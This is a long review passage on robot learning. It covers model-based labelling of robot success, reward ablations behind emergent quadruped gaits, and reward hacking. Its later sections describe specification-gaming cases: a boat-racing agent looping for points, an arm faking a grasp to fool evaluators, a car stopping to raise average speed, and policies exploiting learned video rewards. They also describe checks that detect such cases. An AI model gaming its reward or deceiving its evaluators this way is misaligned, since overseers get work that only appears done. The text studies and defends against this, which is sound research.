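The simplest labelling task is deciding whether the robot succeeded. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,197 object-manipulation attempts from 14 sources. It measured balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of successes and failures that a model labels correctly, so guessing scores 0.5. The best model scored 0.77. The models did well when they only had to see which object had moved, but none exceeded 0.60 on assembly tasks where success depended on fine contact. Distinguishing a pour onto a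 rim from one just inside it may be closer to these harder tasks. Cropping the video to the part that showed the outcome raised the best score by about two points.

The panel did not include the strongest models of autumn 2026, so a newer model might do better. Training a model specifically to detect robot failures does not reliably help. The five models trained this way all scored below every general-purpose model except the smallest. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) reports a trained judge with 95.2% balanced accuracy on new attempts by a familiar robot model. On robots and laboratories it had not seen, the judge ranked a random success above a random failure 89% of the time, compared with 90% for the model it was built from.

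The direction of the errors also varies. Navasardyan and colleagues found that models tended to call an attempt a success when the evidence was unclear. In *OSCAR* (2026), by contrast, a model matched the human verdict on 78 of 100 clips and mostly erred the other way, missing about a third of the real successes. A researcher therefore can't assume the bias runs in one direction and correct for it, and has to check the chosen model on human-labelled clips from the same sweep.

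Agreement between models is a weak substitute for that check. In *Reconstruction or Semantics?* (2026), three models rated the same robot trajectories, and even the pair chosen as judges agreed only moderately. High agreement can be even more misleading. In *FailBench*, the two models with the most similar errors made them because both answered "failure" almost regardless of the video.

Sorting behaviours into skills is harder still. In *Video2Skill*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed 19 open models a stream of robot and kitchen videos and asked them to build a library of skills, reusing an old name or creating a new one as needed. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is a perfect grouping, none scored above 27. When one small model updated the library directly from the kitchen videos, it recognised 99% of repeated skills but only 9% of new ones. When it first described each event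 in words and updated the library from the description, it recognised 92% of new skills but also gave new names to most of the repeated ones.

Training on examples improved the grouping, but the trained models still rarely added a skill and almost never gave a new name to a skill missing from their training. This is the worst weakness for a labeller in a search for emergent behaviour, because it would label a new skill, such as watering, as a known one, such as pouring.

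Models do better when the categories are fixed and the input is text. In *PAIR* (2026), three people and a language model independently assigned skills from a set list to 100 written requests for household robots. Agreement (kappa) was 0.86 between the model and the human majority, and averaged 0.79 between pairs of people. This suggests giving a model written definitions and a summary of the measured motion along with the video.

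People can label a sweep the size of the pouring study themselves, since 750 trials at about ten seconds each make just over two hours of video. In a much larger sweep, a model could sort the clear cases while people label a random sample blind, along with everything the model marks as unusual. The random sample matters most because it can reveal new behaviours that the model has put in an existing category.

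## Finding which reward term causes a behaviour: the gaits of legged robots

A reward sweep can show that a behaviour tends to appear under certain weights. To find which reward term produces it, researchers use ablation, which means removing one term, retraining the robot with everything else unchanged, and checking whether the behaviour disappears. Much of the best evidence comes from four-legged robots, whose gaits are easy to tell apart by the order in which the feet land. In a walk, the feet land one at a time. In a trot, diagonal pairs of legs move together, and in a pace, the two legs on the same side move together. In a bound, the front pair alternates with the back pair. In a pronk or bounce, all four feet land at about the same time.

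### Three speeds, three gaits

Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots*, trained the A1, a 12-kilogram robot made by Unitree, with a reward of three terms:

$$r = \underbrace{-20\,|v_x - v^*| - v_y^2 - \omega^2}_{\text{movement}}\;\underbrace{-\;0.04\,P}_{\text{energy}}\;\underbrace{+\;20\,v^*}_{\text{survival}}$$

$v^*$ is the target speed, $v_x$ and $v_y$ are the forward and sideways speeds, $\omega$ is the turning rate, and $P$ is the total mechanical power of the 12 motors (the sum of each motor's torque times its joint speed). A robot that stands still loses $20v^*$ for missing the target speed and gains $20v^*$ for staying up, so its net reward is zero at any target speed. A robot that moves at exactly the target speed earns $20v^*$ minus the energy penalty.

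The team trained a separate policy for each of three target speeds, using the same reward weights. At 0.375 metres per second the robot walked, at 0.9 it trotted, and at 1.5 it bounced, with all its feet off the ground for about half of each cycle. The reward has no term for feet or their timing, and nobody programmed a gait, so these gaits were emergent.

For comparison, the team used a model-based controller, which plans its forces from a physics model and follows a footfall pattern that someone has chosen. The table gives the energy (presumably in joules) that each controller used to travel one metre in simulation.

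| Target speed (m/s) | Gait | Learned policy | Model-based controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.375 | Walk | 30.7 | 87.0 |
| 0.9 | Trot | 41.2 | 77.2 |
| 1.5 | Bounce | 90.7 | 93.9 |

The learned policies used 65%, 47% and 3% less energy than the model-based controller. Both controllers used the same gait at each speed, so these savings come from how the robot moved within the gait. The model-based controller doesn't minimise energy use when it swings a leg forward, which probably explains much of the difference. Running the model-based controller in all three gaits over overlapping ranges of speed gives better evidence about the choice of gait. Walking used the least energy at low speeds, trotting in the middle and bouncing at high speeds, which matches the gaits the learned policies used.

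The gaits also transferred to the physical robot without further training. Its feet landed in the same order as in simulation, and it averaged 0.396, 0.914 and 1.714 metres per second over three trials at each target speed. The fastest policy overshot its target by 14%. The robot could still walk and trot while carrying two water bottles weighing 1 kilogram, twice the heaviest load in training. The team didn't test the bounce with this load because the operator needed to be able to lift the robot quickly if something went wrong.

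When Fu and colleagues removed the energy term, the robot tapped its feet rapidly at all three speeds, a movement that could burn out real motors. When they kept the energy term but removed the small bumps from the training ground, all ten training runs ended in tilted, unstable gaits. The energy penalty was therefore necessary for the natural-looking gaits but not sufficient.

The team then tried to train one policy for all speeds by drawing target speeds at random. The policy learned only to walk and trot, and it trotted at high speeds even though bouncing used less energy. This looks like a failure of training, since a better gait was already known, and the team also blamed the difficulty of the search. They fixed it by having the new policy copy the three single-speed policies at first, then gradually phasing out the copying. The final policy changed gait smoothly with speed, but it had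 learned the three gaits from the earlier policies' examples.

### What each part of LoComposition does

In *LoComposition*, Kordos, Franz and colleagues (2026) ran a more thorough set of ablations. They trained Unitree's Go2 to cross stairs, platforms, slopes and rough ground. The reward had two terms, one for following speed commands and one penalising mechanical power. The penalty's weight rose to 0.008 during training. The robot received a map of the heights around it and had to respect limits on joint torque, speed and acceleration, on changes in its commands, and on body tilt.

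The limits work by taking away reward. At each step the algorithm computes

$$\delta = \max_i\; p_i\,\min\!\left(\frac{e_i}{\bar e_i},\,1\right)$$

where $e_i$ is the amount by which the robot exceeds limit $i$ (zero if it stays within it), $\bar e_i$ is a running average of the largest recent excesses, and $p_i$ is at most 0.25. The robot keeps a share $1-\delta$ of that step's reward, and its later rewards shrink by the same share. For example, the torque limit is 20 newton-metres. If the largest recent excesses average 10 and the robot exceeds the limit by 5, then δ is 0.125 and it loses an eighth of its reward from that point on.

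The team trained 12 seeds of every version in the table below, except the one that replaces the limits with penalties, which had three.

| Version | Gait | Cost of transport, flat ground | Terrain level reached | Violations of the worst-kept limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | Trot | 0.28 | 3.11 | 0.5% of steps |
| No energy penalty | Bound | 1.18 | 3.72 | 0.9% |
| No limits | Not named | 1.53 | 2.5 | 53.4% |
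| Limits replaced by reward penalties | Trot | 0.34 | 3.01 | 1.9% |
| No terrain map | Feels ahead with one leg | Too little walking to measure | 1.4 | 1.4% |
| Gait rules added | Bound | 0.43 | 2.65 | 0.9% |
| Gait rules added, no energy penalty | Bound | 0.94 | 3.33 | 0.7% |
| Gait rules on smooth ground only, no energy penalty | Bound | 1.10 | 3.23 | 0.9% |
| Conventional reward with many terms | Not named | 0.64 | 3.0 | 13.3% |

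Cost of transport is energy divided by the product of weight and distance, so lower is better. The terrain level measures how far the robot has progressed through a training course that gets harder, so it is useful only for comparing versions.

Removing the energy penalty changed the trot into a bound and more than quadrupled the cost of transport. Kordos and colleagues don't report how many seeds produced each gait, but the spread of the results suggests that all 12 runs of the full method trotted. The full method's cost of transport was 0.28 with a 95% interval of ±0.01, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.016 between runs. A single bounding run, even at the lowest cost of transport the table lists for a bound (0.43), would have pushed the standard deviation above 0.04. If all 12 runs did trot, the calculation used earlier for repeated seeds implies that the method produces a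 trot at least 74% of the time.

A rough version of cross-scoring also suggests that the penalty changed which gait scores best, rather than only helping the search. The Go2 weighs about 15 kilograms, so at 1 metre per second the bound uses about 170 watts and the trot about 40. The penalty per step is about 1.4 for the bound and 0.3 for the trot, while the reward for following commands can't exceed 1.5, so the trot easily scores higher. Without the penalty, the bound would probably score a little higher, because it followed speed commands slightly more closely and reached harder terrain.

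The team also varied the penalty's weight. As the weight rose, the cost of transport fell steadily, as it should if training finds a near-optimal policy each time. The terrain level also fell gradually. The robot learned to move at every weight they tried.

### When one component depends on another

The version without limits still had the energy penalty, yet its cost of transport was 1.53, higher than the bound's. Evidently the penalty produces an economical gait only when the limits are in place. Without them, according to Kordos and colleagues, the policy made progress by exploiting simulator inaccuracies, with movements that a real Go2 couldn't safely make. A version with neither the limits nor the penalty would show what the penalty does by itself, but the study doesn't include one.

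It does include a double ablation, which removes both the terrain map and the energy penalty. With the map, removing the penalty raised the terrain level from 3.11 to 3.72. Without the map, removing the penalty made no clear difference (1.43 with the penalty, 1.36 without). So the penalty limits how far the robot gets only if the robot can see the ground ahead, because a robot that can't see gets stuck early either way.

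The versions with gait rules show that a lower cost of transport doesn't necessarily mean a different gait. These rules constrained how long each foot stayed in the air and how many feet touched the ground at once. Under them, the energy penalty cut the cost of transport from 0.94 to 0.43, but the robot kept bounding. The team tried three settings for the air-time rule, and none led to the trot.

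The result also depends on whether a limit is a reward term or a separate constraint. The team tried replacing the limits with penalties of three strengths, and only the middle one led to a stable trot. That robot exceeded the torque limit about 15 times as often as the one trained with the full method.

Ablations need more care when the effects are smaller. In *Acrobotics*, Gagné-Labelle, Atanassov and Havoutis (2025) trained a robot on an obstacle course and removed parts of its inputs and reward. They ran the full version four times and calculated a 90% prediction interval, the range in which one more run should fall. If an ablated policy landed inside it, they counted the removed part as having no significant effect. With only four runs, the interval extends 2.6 standard deviations either side of the average, compared with 1.9 for 12 runs. The interval for the share of attempts that completed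 the course ran from 87% to above 100%, so on this measure a removed part counted as significant only if the share fell below 87%.

A policy without a memory of recent states completed 88% of its attempts, which was inside the interval. But it did no better than the worst of the four full runs, and the team concluded that the memory might matter after all. They found reward terms even harder to judge, because some are meant to make the robot move naturally. They measured this only by joint torque, a proxy for energy use, which is itself a proxy for natural movement.

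### The better policy in simulation did worse on the robot

The bounding policy looked like the more capable of the two on the training course. Kordos and colleagues then ran both policies on a physical Go2 at a commanded speed of 1 metre per second, without further training, and counted any human intervention as a failure.

| Course | Bound (no energy penalty) | Trot (full method) |
|---|---|---|
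| Flat ground | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Ramp up, then a 10 cm platform | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 10 cm and 20 cm steps, then a steep ramp down | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

The difference is barely significant at the usual threshold on the hardest course (p = 0.048 by the exact test) and not significant on the middle course (p = 0.44). The trials also appear to test just one policy of each kind repeatedly, so they provide less evidence about how policies trained with other seeds would perform.

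On flat ground, the real robot's cost of transport was 0.73 when trotting and 1.49 when bounding. Trotting's advantage was about twofold, down from fourfold in simulation, although the team warn that the hardware sensor readings are noisy. On the two obstacle courses, the bounding robot exceeded the limit it broke most often on 14% to 16% of steps, compared with under 1% in simulation.

To find out why the bound transferred so badly, the team compared the two gaits in simulation. The bounding robot was in the air 22% to 26% of the time, when it couldn't push itself back on course. The trotting robot always had at least one foot on the ground. The bound also had 65% higher joint acceleration and harder landings.

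They then added a delay of 20 milliseconds to each policy's commands. The policies issue commands 50 times a second, so each command arrived one step late. The trot's velocity error rose from 0.19 to 0.26 metres per second, while the bound's rose from 0.17 to 0.47. In one run on rough ground, the bounding robot tipped over after about five seconds and the trotting one carried on.

The delay test makes poor timing a plausible cause of the failures, but it doesn't show how much delay the real robot had. Neither policy was trained with this delay. Retraining the bounding policy with random delays would show whether the gait itself is fragile or whether the policy only lacked training with late commands.

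### Why LoComposition trots at every speed

Robots trained with the full method trotted at every commanded speed, whereas those in the 2021 study walked at low speeds. Kordos and colleagues suggest that one possible cause is their penalty on power, which they do not divide by the distance travelled.

They had in mind Liang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Energy Regularization for Autonomous Gait Transition and Energy-Efficient Quadruped Locomotion*. That team's energy term is

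$$R_{\text{energy}} = \exp\left(-\frac{\sum_i |\tau_i|\,|\dot q_i|}{1000\,|v_x| + 500\,|\omega|}\right)$$

where $\tau_i$ and $\dot q_i$ are the torque and speed of joint $i$. When the robot moves in a straight line, the fraction is proportional to the energy used per metre. With this term at a weight of 1, a single policy on a physical Unitree Go1 walked at low speed and trotted at higher speeds, and above about 1.7 metres per second all its feet left the ground between steps. At a weight of 0 it bounced at every speed. At 1.5 it stopped moving when told to go faster than 1.9 metres per second, because the energy saved was worth more than following the command.

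But Fu and colleagues didn't divide by distance either, and their robot walked. They trained one policy per speed, with a survival bonus that grew with the target speed. To help separate these differences, suppose that walking at 0.375 metres per second would save 10 joules per metre compared with trotting, which is 3.75 watts.

- In LoComposition, the saving is worth 0.008 × 3.75 = 0.03 per step, or 2% of the maximum reward of 1.5 for following commands.
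- In the 2021 reward, it is worth 0.04 × 3.75 = 0.15 per step, or 2% of the 7.5 that the robot earns, before the energy penalty, for moving at exactly the target speed.

At this speed, energy has about the same relative weight in both rewards, so a weak energy penalty alone can't explain why one robot walked and the other trotted.

The mixture of speeds is a better candidate. In LoComposition, saving 10 joules per metre raises the reward by 0.12 per step at 1.5 metres per second, four times as much as at 0.375. Training one policy on all speeds therefore rewards economy most at high speed, and the policy may keep its fast gait when it slows down. Dividing energy by distance or training a separate policy for each speed avoids this imbalance.

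Even this is probably not the full explanation. The mixed-speed policy in the 2021 study had the same imbalance, but it kept the walk and lost the fast gait. The studies also differ in other ways. Kordos and colleagues trained on much rougher ground and phased in the energy penalty, so the robot may have settled on a gait before the penalty reached full strength. The 2021 formula also subtracts braking energy from the total, while the other two add it. Retraining LoComposition with its penalty divided by speed, and nothing else changed, would test the explanation directly.

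Dividing the energy term by distance doesn't determine which gait appears at low speeds. In *Energy-Efficient Gait Adaptation via Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, Issa, Singh and colleagues (2026) used nearly the same term on AlienGo, a larger robot. It paced at low speeds, walked at moderate ones and trotted at high ones. One policy set leg timing, step frequency and posture every half second, and another policy, trained beforehand on many such settings, carried them out. The designers therefore built in the range of possible gaits, and only the choice between them emerged.

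### Falls as a rival explanation

Shafiee, Bellegarda and Ijspeert (2024), in *Viability leads to the emergence of gait transitions*, argue that animals and robots change gait mainly to avoid falling. They call a state viable if the robot can still avoid a fall from there. Biologists have long disagreed about the role of energy in gait changes. Horses seem to choose gaits that save energy, but they also switch from a trot to a gallop at a speed where galloping still uses more energy than trotting, perhaps to limit the peak forces on their legs.

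The team trained a simulated A1 to cross eight gaps of 14 to 20 centimetres, separated by platforms 14 centimetres long. The robot trotted up to the first gap and pronked across. Its cost of transport rose from 0.84 to 0.93 and the peak forces on its feet increased, so neither saving energy nor reducing impacts can explain the switch. A physical A1 also switched from trotting to pronking while crossing four gaps of up to 30 centimetres at 1.3 metres per second, although it got the positions of the gaps from a simulation instead of its own sensors.

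The team then trained 64 policies, one for each combination of four possible weights for each of viability, energy and peak force. The best policy, which had a high weight on viability and low weights on the other two, crossed 99.25% of gaps. All 16 policies with no weight on viability stood still.

This last result is weaker evidence than it may seem. The viability term rewards forward progress, which a robot can sustain only if it doesn't fall. When the weight is zero, the robot has no incentive to approach the gaps, and it can avoid falling by standing still. The ablation therefore shows that the robot needs an incentive to move. Shafiee and colleagues call the importance of this term unsurprising.

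Two other results are more convincing. A policy trained without an energy or force term still changed gait and crossed 98.67% of gaps. When the team restricted the robot to a single gait, it succeeded only 48% of the time with a walk, 25% with a bound and 13% with a trot. On this course, the switch to a pronk doesn't depend on an energy penalty, and the robot usually falls when restricted to one of the other gaits tested.

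The two accounts are compatible if energy matters mainly when several gaits would work. On flat ground a robot can walk, trot or bound without falling, so an energy penalty can determine which gait it learns. Few gaits will get it over a row of gaps, so there the terrain largely determines the gait. In the 64-policy experiment, high weights on energy made the robot worse at crossing gaps, much as Kordos and colleagues found on rough ground.

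It's harder to separate the two on flat ground, where switching from a walk to a trot at the right speed both saved energy and helped the robot withstand sideways pushes. The Go2's trot also saved energy and led to fewer failures on the real robot. In that ablation, however, the team changed only the energy penalty, so the penalty caused the change in gait. The training had not directly rewarded the trot's greater reliability on hardware.

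### Setting the gait directly

An emergent gait may be only the best one that training happened to find. To check, researchers can impose other gaits and compare them. One way is to specify the gait in the reward. In *Bridge the Gap*, Stasica, Bick and colleagues (2025) penalised a Go2 for departing from the footfall pattern of a trot, a pace or a bound, and it learned all three. When they tried the same with a pronk, the robot learned something like a trot instead. They trained only one seed per policy, so the failure may have been bad luck, but it shows that specifying a gait in the reward doesn't guarantee that the robot will learn it.

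In *Learning optimal gaits and styles for terrain-adaptive quadruped locomotion*, Bellegarda and Ijspeert (2026) built the gait into the robot's controls instead. Each leg follows an oscillator, a repeating signal that moves the foot through its cycle. Links between the four oscillators keep them at fixed offsets, such as half a cycle between the diagonal pairs in a trot. The policy can adjust step length, step frequency, body height and how high the feet lift, but it can't change the order in which the feet move. One policy learned 11 gaits on seven kinds of terrain, all under the same reward.

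Robots trained without such links most often learn to trot. The trot had the lowest cost of transport in only about a quarter of the combinations of terrain and speed. On nearly flat ground, walks, the amble (a relative of the walk) and the pace generally had the lowest cost of transport. The trot kept the body steadiest, with the least rotation, in more than half of the combinations.

Each of the 11 gaits ranked first on energy, steadiness or smoothness in at least one test condition. Each had many chances to do so, because seven terrains, five levels of difficulty, four speeds and three measures make 420 comparisons, and the team counted results within 5% of each other as ties. The averages also include only robots that finished the course, so a gait that often fails can still score well. Bellegarda and Ijspeert point out that the rankings depend on the shared reward, whose weights may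 suit some gaits better than others.

The team also trained a policy with no links between the legs, under the same reward. It could use any of the 11 gaits or a new one, but on most measures the best imposed gait usually beat it. The main exception was smoothness, where it often came first. A single policy that learned to move and choose its gait at the same time typically settled on one gait, so the team first trained a policy to use all 11 and then trained a second one to choose between them. The version that minimised power was the only one to use a particular slow walk, and it switched to bounding gaits at gaps and large steps.

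These results make it more likely that the Go2's slow trot in LoComposition is not its most energy-efficient gait, although they come from a different robot and controller. Researchers could make the Go2 walk at 0.4 metres per second and score both the walk and the learned trot under the LoComposition reward. This would help show whether the reward favours the trot or the search failed to find the walk.

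## Checking whether the behaviour exploits the reward

Ablation can show which reward term causes a behaviour, and cross-scoring can show that the behaviour earns more reward than the alternatives. Neither shows that the reward measures what the designer wants. If the written reward (the proxy) differs from the true objective, the designer may reject the policy that earns the most reward, and better training makes that policy easier to find.

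### What counts as reward hacking

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. It applies to a proxy reward, a true reward and a set of policies that the robot could follow. The two rewards are hackable if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') > J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi') < J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$$

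where $J$ is the expected return. Switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ then raises the proxy return and lowers the true one.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1, but the proxy rewards only the attic.

| Policy | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the bedroom and the kitchen | 0 | 2 |
| Clean only the attic | 1 | 1 |

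Switching to the attic raises the proxy return by 1 and lowers the true return by 1, so this proxy is hackable. If the proxy rewards both the attic and the bedroom, no switch between policies raises the proxy return while lowering the true return, as long as each policy always cleans the same rooms. If policies can include random choices, the proxy is hackable again. Switching from cleaning only the kitchen to cleaning the attic half the time, and otherwise doing nothing, raises the proxy return from 0 to 0.5 and lowers the true return from 1 to 0.5.

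Skalse and colleagues prove that, if policies may act at random, two rewards are unhackable only when they rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. Practically every reward for a real robot is therefore hackable, so an engineer learns little about a particular gait from knowing that its reward is hackable.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, judge the trained policy instead. They start from a base policy, such as an existing controller, and require the proxy to be positively correlated with the true reward in the situations the base policy reaches. They say reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy has a lower true return than the base policy. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same definition. For a new gait, the natural base policy is the gait the robot had before the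 reward changed. A weak base policy, such as standing still, makes the test too easy to pass because almost any gait travels further.

### Three robots that exploited their rewards

*Walking, Rolling, and Beyond* added a reward for angular velocity to get its TARS-inspired robot to roll. When this term dominated, the robot rocked in place, which produced plenty of angular velocity but no forward progress.

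A simple version of the reward shows how this can happen. Suppose the robot earns its forward speed plus $w$ times its rate of rotation in either direction. The robot eventually rolled at 0.51 metres per second, or about 4.1 radians per second for its size. If rocking averages 5 radians per second (an invented figure), rolling earns $0.51 + 4.1w$ and rocking earns $5w$, so rocking earns more when $w$ is above about 0.57. Counting backward rotation as negative would remove the incentive, because the two halves of each rock would cancel.

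The team fixed the problem by locking the robot's outer hips at 90 degrees, which gave it the shape of a wheel. This changed which policies were available, and the robot then learned to roll. Changing the reward without the lock never produced a proper roll, so training may also have failed to find one.

Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated arm to stack one Lego brick on another. At each step, the arm could earn 0.125 for having its fingers around the first brick, 0.25 for having the brick at least 3 centimetres above the table, and 1 for having it stacked. The 0.25 reward was meant to detect a grasp. While designing it, the team measured the height from the wrong point on the brick, and the arm earned the reward by flipping the brick over.

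*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes the reward as the height of the brick's bottom face, which rises when the brick is turned upside down. The paper notes that a fuller specification would also require the top face to be above the bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the other brick.

In another failure, the arm held on to the brick and never stacked it, because letting go would end the grasping reward before the stacking reward began. This looks more like a problem with training. With 100 steps left, holding on earns a total of 25 before discounting. Suppose an attempt to stack takes ten steps without reward, then earns 1 per step if it works and nothing if it fails. The attempt is worthwhile only if it succeeds more than about 28% of the time, which an arm early in training can't manage. A skilled arm would earn far more by stacking.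 Popov and colleagues' final policies stacked the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 trials.

In the third case, a network had learned the reward from human judgements. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) describes the method. People watch two clips, each one or two seconds long, and choose the better one. The network gives each step a predicted reward $\hat r$, and training adjusts it so that

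$$P(\text{clip 1 preferred}) = \frac{e^{\sum \hat r_1}}{e^{\sum \hat r_1} + e^{\sum \hat r_2}}$$

matches people's choices, where each sum runs over the steps of one clip. The policy then learns to maximise $\hat r$. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that a robot trained to grasp objects instead put its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping. The reward model had learned the evaluators' mistake. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

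In the best-known case, described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), an agent playing a boat-racing video game circled a lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. On average, it scored 20% more than human players without finishing the race.

### When more capable agents do worse

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested how reward hacking changes as agents become more capable. They used four simulated environments: motorway traffic with some self-driving cars, the response to a COVID outbreak, insulin dosing for a diabetic patient, and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed rewards of three kinds:

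- Misweighting: the proxy has the right terms but the wrong weights, such as too small a penalty for changing lanes.
- Wrong ontology: the proxy uses a different quantity to stand for the goal, such as average speed in place of commuting time.
- Wrong scope: the proxy measures the right kind of thing in too small an area, such as speed only near a junction.

For each reward, they trained policies with networks of different sizes and scored them on the true reward as well. In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as the networks grew. In four of those five, it fell suddenly, because the larger networks had switched to a different strategy.

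In one traffic task, a self-driving car controlled by a small network joined the motorway and briefly slowed the cars behind it. Larger networks stopped the car on the slip road. Suppose 20 cars are already on the motorway, and all 21 travel at 18 metres per second when the car joins. If the car stops instead and the other 20 speed up to 20 metres per second, the average speed rises from 18 to about 19, although the stopped car's passenger never arrives.

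A close correlation between the proxy and the true reward did little to prevent reward hacking, which occurred even though the two were positively correlated in most cases over 30 episodes of a trained policy. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. Every detector they reported scored below 60% on at least one of five tasks, where 50% is chance. Such a detector would be poorly suited to finding emergent behaviour anyway, because useful new behaviours also involve unusual actions.

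None of the four environments contains a legged robot or a robot arm, so the study doesn't show how often robots hack their rewards or how large a network has to be before they do. But designers can make the same kinds of mistake in robot rewards. For example, a reward for pouring that omits spillage resembles Pan and colleagues' COVID reward that omitted political cost. Engineers also make robots more capable in the ways the study tested, by training policies for longer, controlling motors more finely and adding better sensors. Pan and colleagues found that each of these changes could lower the true reward, but they tested each in only one environment.

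Laidlaw and colleagues reused three of the environments and found a partial remedy. They subtract a penalty from the proxy return when a policy visits situations that the base policy rarely meets:

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) - \sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the base policy, $r$ is its correlation with the true reward, and $\chi^2$ measures how far the two policies' distributions of states and actions differ. The penalty needs to be larger when the correlation is weaker. In the traffic task, true rewards are given in thousands, and less negative is better. The base policy had a true reward of −2.28, training on the proxy alone gave −57.38, and training with the best penalty of this kind gave −1.15.

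This method suits an engineer who wants to improve an existing behaviour safely. It is less helpful for finding new ones, because the penalty discourages unfamiliar states whether or not they are useful. For example, it could discourage a walking robot from learning to hop, because a hopping robot spends much of its time in states that a walking robot never reaches.

### Rewards learned from video

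Robots increasingly learn from reward models that use camera images to score how well the robot followed an instruction. In *RoboReward*, Lee and Wagenmaker (2026) trained one on large collections of real robot data. A physical robot learned better from its scores than from those of Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model for robotics, though human scores still worked best. *Robometer* (2026), which introduced a competing model, found that in cluttered scenes RoboReward often gave the top score when the robot handled the wrong object. A robot trained on those scores often dropped corn into a dish rack when it should have put it in a pot.

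In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) found the same kind of flaw in Robometer. They trained a simulated arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. Some policies learned from Robometer's scores and others from the simulator's record of whether the task was complete. The team then ran policies of both kinds on a physical arm without further training.

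| Training reward | Success, simulated | Wrong drawer, simulated | Success, real | Wrong drawer, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Simulator's record | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Repaired Robometer | 31.3% | 16.0% | 18.3% | 10.8% |

The "wrong drawer" columns count trials in which the robot opened the upper drawer and failed at the task. With Robometer, both this failure and success became more common. The comparison with the simulator's record is strong evidence that the reward caused the increase in failures, because the initial policy, task and training algorithm were the same. In the main simulated comparison, the difference had a p-value of 0.008, the lowest that an exact two-sided test can give with five training runs per reward.

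Whether this counts as reward hacking depends on the true objective. If only success matters, the policy improved on its starting point, so Laidlaw and colleagues' definition doesn't apply. If opening the wrong drawer is as bad as a success is good, the policy is slightly worse than its starting point, because the 10.9-point loss from wrong drawers outweighs the 10.2-point gain in successes.

In the usual test, Robometer ranked a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, but most of the failures were attempts that achieved very little, which are easy to recognise. When the failure involved the wrong drawer, Robometer ranked the success higher 54% of the time, barely better than guessing.

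Luo and colleagues explain the result with a standard formula for training that keeps the new policy close to the old one. If $p_0(c)$ is the initial frequency of outcome $c$ and $r_c$ is its reward, the frequency after training is

$$p(c) \propto p_0(c)\,e^{r_c/\beta}$$

where a smaller $\beta$ means stronger optimisation. (This simple form treats every episode with the same outcome as earning the same reward.) Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong drawers and, by subtraction, about 0.18 for other failures. At $\beta = 0.5$, the formula takes successes from 17% to 30% and wrong drawers from 14% to 23%, while other failures fall from 69% to 47%. Wrong drawers don't have to outscore successes to become more common. Under weak optimisation, they only have to score above the average.

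This suggests a quick check before training. The engineer runs the initial policy, labels the outcomes and scores every episode with the reward model. If a type of failure scores higher than the episodes it could replace, training will probably make it more common. The check predicted the result correctly in all nine of Luo and colleagues' simulated studies, and they made seven of those predictions before training. It used 120 to 512 episodes, compared with 5,040 for one training run. The evidence covers only two tasks, opening a drawer and stacking a cube, and the engineer has to think of the type of failure first.

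A policy that passes the check may fail it later. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of automatic checking in the training of language models, notes that a policy can exploit a false positive only if it can reach the situation that triggers it. A robot that can't yet reach the upper drawer would pass, but might fail once more training lets it reach the drawer. According to *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of automatic judges for robot policies, research on how far a robot can optimise a learned score before the score stops tracking the task is "largely undeveloped".

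### First check: break the return into its terms

The easiest way to check a new behaviour under an ordinary written reward is to total each reward term separately and compare the totals with those of the old behaviour. If the new behaviour earns more from a supporting term, such as spin, and less from the term for the task itself, the supporting term is the one most likely being exploited.

Comparing behaviours term by term matters more than any term's share of the total. With $w = 1$ in the rolling example, spin provides 89% of the reward even for rolling, the behaviour the designer wants. Rocking stands out because it earns 0.9 more from spin than rolling does and nothing for forward speed.

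This check can miss an exploit. The breakdown would have shown the flipped brick as successful grasping. It also can't show a penalty that the designer left out of the reward, and a visual reward model often gives a single score that can't be broken down.

### Second check: track an outcome that training never used

The engineer also needs a measure of the true objective that was not used in training, such as distance travelled for the rolling robot or the bricks' final positions for the arm. If the new policy does worse on this measure than the old one, that is good evidence of reward hacking, provided the measure captures what the designer wants. If it does better, the engineer can rule out hacking only on that measure. In the drawer task, the success rate alone would not have revealed the problem, so it helps to count specific kinds of failure as well.

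The measure used to check a behaviour shouldn't share the reward's weaknesses. A person watching through the original camera would have approved the fake grasp, but a sensor on the object would have shown that the object hadn't moved. *No Free Checker* describes rescoring a policy with a panel of judges that weren't used in training, but these judges may make the same mistake as the reward. On the drawer task, RoboReward gave successful attempts and attempts on the wrong drawer the same average score, 0.95 out of 1, so adding it to a panel would not have exposed Robometer's error.

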